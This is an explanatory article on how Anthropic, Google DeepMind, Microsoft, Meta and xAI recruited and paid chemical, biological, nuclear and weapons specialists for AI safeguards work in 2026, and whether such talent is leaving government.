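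Some of the 32 Anthropic openings that Axios counted in July concerned financial scams and cybercrime, so the company wanted fewer than 32 weapons specialists. Axios put the pay in the mid to upper $200,000s. The Next Web reported this as "mid-six-figure salaries", which most readers would take to mean about $500,000.

Two of the posts closely resembled the March job: *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Chem & Explosives Harms* (2026) and *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms* (2026). Both paid $245,000 to $285,000, the same range Anthropic had offered the policy manager. The company had kept the blunt titles that caused confusion in March because it thought they helped it find the right people.

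In September Anthropic advertised for a manager to take over its rules on conventional weapons, again at a salary of $245,000 to $285,000. The job covered every class of weapon, from firearms to autonomous systems that attack without human authorisation. The risks Anthropic listed included a model writing guidance software or operating a weapon itself. Candidates needed experience somewhere like a military research laboratory or a weapons manufacturer.

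The July openings also led to a new entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse*. Like the March entry, it is labelled an "AI hazard", and an AI system wrote the explanation. The OECD tells readers not to report such entries as its official view, so the label does not mean that the OECD has found the recruitment dangerous or Anthropic at fault. Counts of the hazards in the monitor will still include this entry, which is a reason to be careful with them.

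### Policy, enforcement and threat intelligence

Anthropic's best-paid weapons post that summer was *Threat Intel Manager, CBRN-E & Advanced Weapons* (2026), listed on 21 July at $375,000 to $455,000. The job is in threat intelligence, the investigation of people who try to misuse Anthropic's models. The work differs from that of the other two kinds of job, despite the similar title.

| | Policy manager | Enforcement analyst | Threat intelligence manager |
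|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | What should the rules allow? | Has this customer broken them? | Who is behind a serious attempt, and what do they intend? |
| Main material | Tests, threat models and rules | Conversations and accounts | Investigations that also use outside sources |
| Staff to manage | None mentioned | None mentioned | A team of investigators |
| Base salary | $245,000–$285,000 | $245,000–$285,000 | $375,000–$455,000 |

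Suppose a customer who claims to run a quarry asks Claude a series of questions about blasting. The policy manager will already have decided which blasting questions Claude may answer. If a classifier flags the conversation, the enforcement analyst reads it and judges whether it looks like quarry work. If it looks like preparation for an attack, the threat intelligence team can investigate whether the customer has other accounts and whether the quarry exists. The team's manager would help decide what action to take and deal with government agencies.

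The jobs overlap. All three involve urgent cases, and the analysts would also design automated systems and point out gaps in the policy. Anthropic warned applicants for the analyst and intelligence jobs that they might see violent, sexual or otherwise disturbing material.

The minimum qualifications for analysts included a relevant degree or professional background, and experience of content moderation or similar work on a large online platform. A career weapons inspector might therefore have been a better match for the policy job.

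In the intelligence advertisement, Anthropic called the team "an emerging function" and wanted the new manager to replace broad checks for harm with methods designed for CBRN weapons. This suggests that Anthropic's investigations in July were less developed than its classifiers, although recruiters often tell senior candidates that there is plenty left to build.

### Other AI companies

In January Konrad searched LinkedIn for similar jobs at other AI start-ups and found only OpenAI's. He noted that Google DeepMind, which is not a start-up, had advertised for a biosecurity researcher more than a year earlier.

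Google DeepMind has since come closest to matching Anthropic. Its undated notice, *Chemist*, is for a 12-month contract. The job requires a doctorate in synthetic organic chemistry, at least two years of additional experience and a thorough understanding of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The chemist would test whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon, and brief the executives who decide whether to release the model. The top salary is $244,000, which is $1,000 less than the lowest Anthropic offered its policy manager, although Google DeepMind's minimum qualifications are much stricter.

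Google DeepMind's *Principal Virologist, Responsible Development and Innovation, DeepMind*, published in July 2026, requires 15 years of work with dangerous pathogens in national security, defence or biosecurity. The salary is $307,000 to $427,000, with a 30 percent target bonus that could bring the total to about $555,000 before equity. Google offered much less for a senior virologist, $174,000 to $253,000 with a 15 percent target bonus. At about the same time, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, a job site for people who want their careers to do as much good as possible, listed a London post at Google DeepMind leading threat modelling for CBRN weapons and explosives.

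Microsoft has also looked for scientific knowledge, but within a general team that attacks its AI products to find weaknesses. *Senior Security Researcher* (2025), an April notice, asks for experience in CBRN or in combining biology or chemistry with AI. *Principal AI Security and Safety Researcher* (2025), a December notice, is for a technical lead on several severe risks, including AI help with chemistry or biology and loss of control over AI systems. Its minimum qualifications are mainly in computing.

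Meta and xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, have advertised jobs more like OpenAI's. Meta's *Research Engineer, Preparedness*, posted in May 2026, includes testing for chemical and biological risks. Candidates need at least three years in machine learning or a related technical role, while a background in CBRN is only an advantage. Some of the wording is very close to OpenAI's, including the "auditable" results and the "high-stakes launches" that depend on them. xAI's *Member of Technical Staff, Safety (Security)* (2026) lists four areas an engineer might choose and gives chemical and biological weapons as an example within one of them. xAI does not ask for knowledge of weapons, and the main interviews begin with a coding test.

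| Job | Background in weapons or a related science | Base salary |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, threat intelligence manager | Required | $375,000–$455,000 |
| Google DeepMind, principal virologist | Required | $307,000–$427,000 |
| Anthropic, conventional weapons manager | Required | $245,000–$285,000 |
| Google DeepMind, chemist | Required | $166,000–$244,000 |
| xAI, safety engineer | Not mentioned | $180,000–$440,000 |
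| Microsoft, principal researcher | An advantage | $139,900–$274,800 |
| Meta, preparedness engineer | An advantage | $154,003–$217,000 |

Microsoft's pay range is higher in San Francisco and New York, where it reaches $304,200. The salaries of the first two jobs show that companies will pay senior specialists as much as machine-learning engineers. Someone who has led investigations into weapons programmes may be even harder to find than a good engineer.

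There is much less information about China. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, studied vacancies at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. They mention none for weapons specialists, but they were investigating the companies' commercial and technical plans, so they could have passed over a few safety jobs. The Strategist's *Job ads show DeepSeek aims for an AI agent with cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) describes posts for engineers who can find and exploit weaknesses in software, but does not mention any in chemistry or biology.

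This doesn't show that Chinese companies ignore the risk, since they could take advice from state institutes or use outside consultants without advertising a job. Size may also matter, because a small company has less room for an expert in one kind of weapon, and DeepSeek had only about 300 staff in mid-2026, compared with a reported 2,500 at Anthropic. Wu and colleagues also found that Chinese developers asked for an average of 1.6 years of experience, which is too little to become a weapons inspector, while American developers asked for 5.5.

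### Where the candidates come from

The OPCW is an obvious source of chemical weapons experts, but it has only about 500 staff, and many of them are not inspectors. It generally limits their service to seven years, so they eventually have to find another job. Many are not American. Anthropic says it sponsors visas, so it could consider people whom OpenAI's "US person" rule would exclude.

National laboratories and the armed forces employ far more of these specialists than the companies do, though few have all the skills the companies want. In its mid-2025 notice for a nuclear researcher, Anthropic asked for experience of government nuclear security programmes, military operations against weapons of mass destruction, classified information and modern machine learning. It called this "a rare combination" and encouraged applications from nuclear experts who were eager to use machine learning.

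Bomb-disposal officers and military chemical defence specialists have practical experience that a laboratory scientist may lack. So do people who helped destroy the American chemical weapons stockpile. That work finished in July 2023, and some of them have presumably been looking for new jobs since.

Academic chemists are the largest group. They can judge whether a procedure would work, but very few have handled a chemical weapon, because the Chemical Weapons Convention tightly restricts work with the most dangerous agents. Google DeepMind asks its chemist for a strong publication record but accepts classified or internal reports from people who have worked in national security. Without that exception, it would probably exclude some of the people who know most about chemical weapons.

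Some of the companies' other preferences also favour people from government. Anthropic would like its threat intelligence manager to have an active Top Secret clearance. A company cannot grant one, so anyone who has it almost certainly got it through government work, either directly or with a contractor.

### Is talent leaving government?

Axios ended its July article by saying that talent was "flocking to the private sector instead of government", but gave no figures. The Next Web's retelling added that fewer than one in a hundred people with AI doctorates go into government. That statistic describes computer scientists and is little evidence about weapons specialists, many of whom already work for the state.

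Pay is better evidence. Most professionals in the US federal civil service are on a pay scale that stops just under $200,000 in 2026. Anthropic's enforcement analysts start at least $45,000 above that maximum, and its threat intelligence manager could earn more than double it, before any equity.

The pay gap is smaller for some candidates. Contractors run most of the American national laboratories and set their own salaries, so the federal pay ceiling does not apply to their staff. OPCW employees generally pay no income tax on their salaries. Soldiers and civil servants may also have good pensions, and a one-year contract at Google DeepMind might not tempt someone with a secure job.

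"Flocking" is too strong a word for the public evidence. A pay gap gives people a reason to move but doesn't show that they have moved. The advertisements show whom the companies want, but none of the companies appears to have published how many weapons specialists it has hired or where they worked before. The former government agents whom Konrad mentioned show that some people have moved, but a few dozen vacancies are very few compared with the thousands of people at a single large national laboratory.

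Even a few departures could hurt a small public team, because a replacement may need years of training and a security clearance. The loss would be most serious in the bodies that check the companies' work, such as the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2026 Effective Altruism's job board listed a vacancy at the UK institute for a senior software engineer to work on chemical and biological risks. The American body's remit also covers chemical weapons. Both need people who can tell whether a company has asked a model the right questions. If most of those people work for the companies, officials will have to rely more on the companies' own explanations. Officials who hope to join an AI company later may also hesitate to criticise it.

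The companies can sometimes use government expertise without hiring anyone. The National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories kept their specialists when they helped build the nuclear classifier. Anthropic planned to share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could work with the agency in the same way. One group of government experts could then help several companies, provided the government can keep enough of them.
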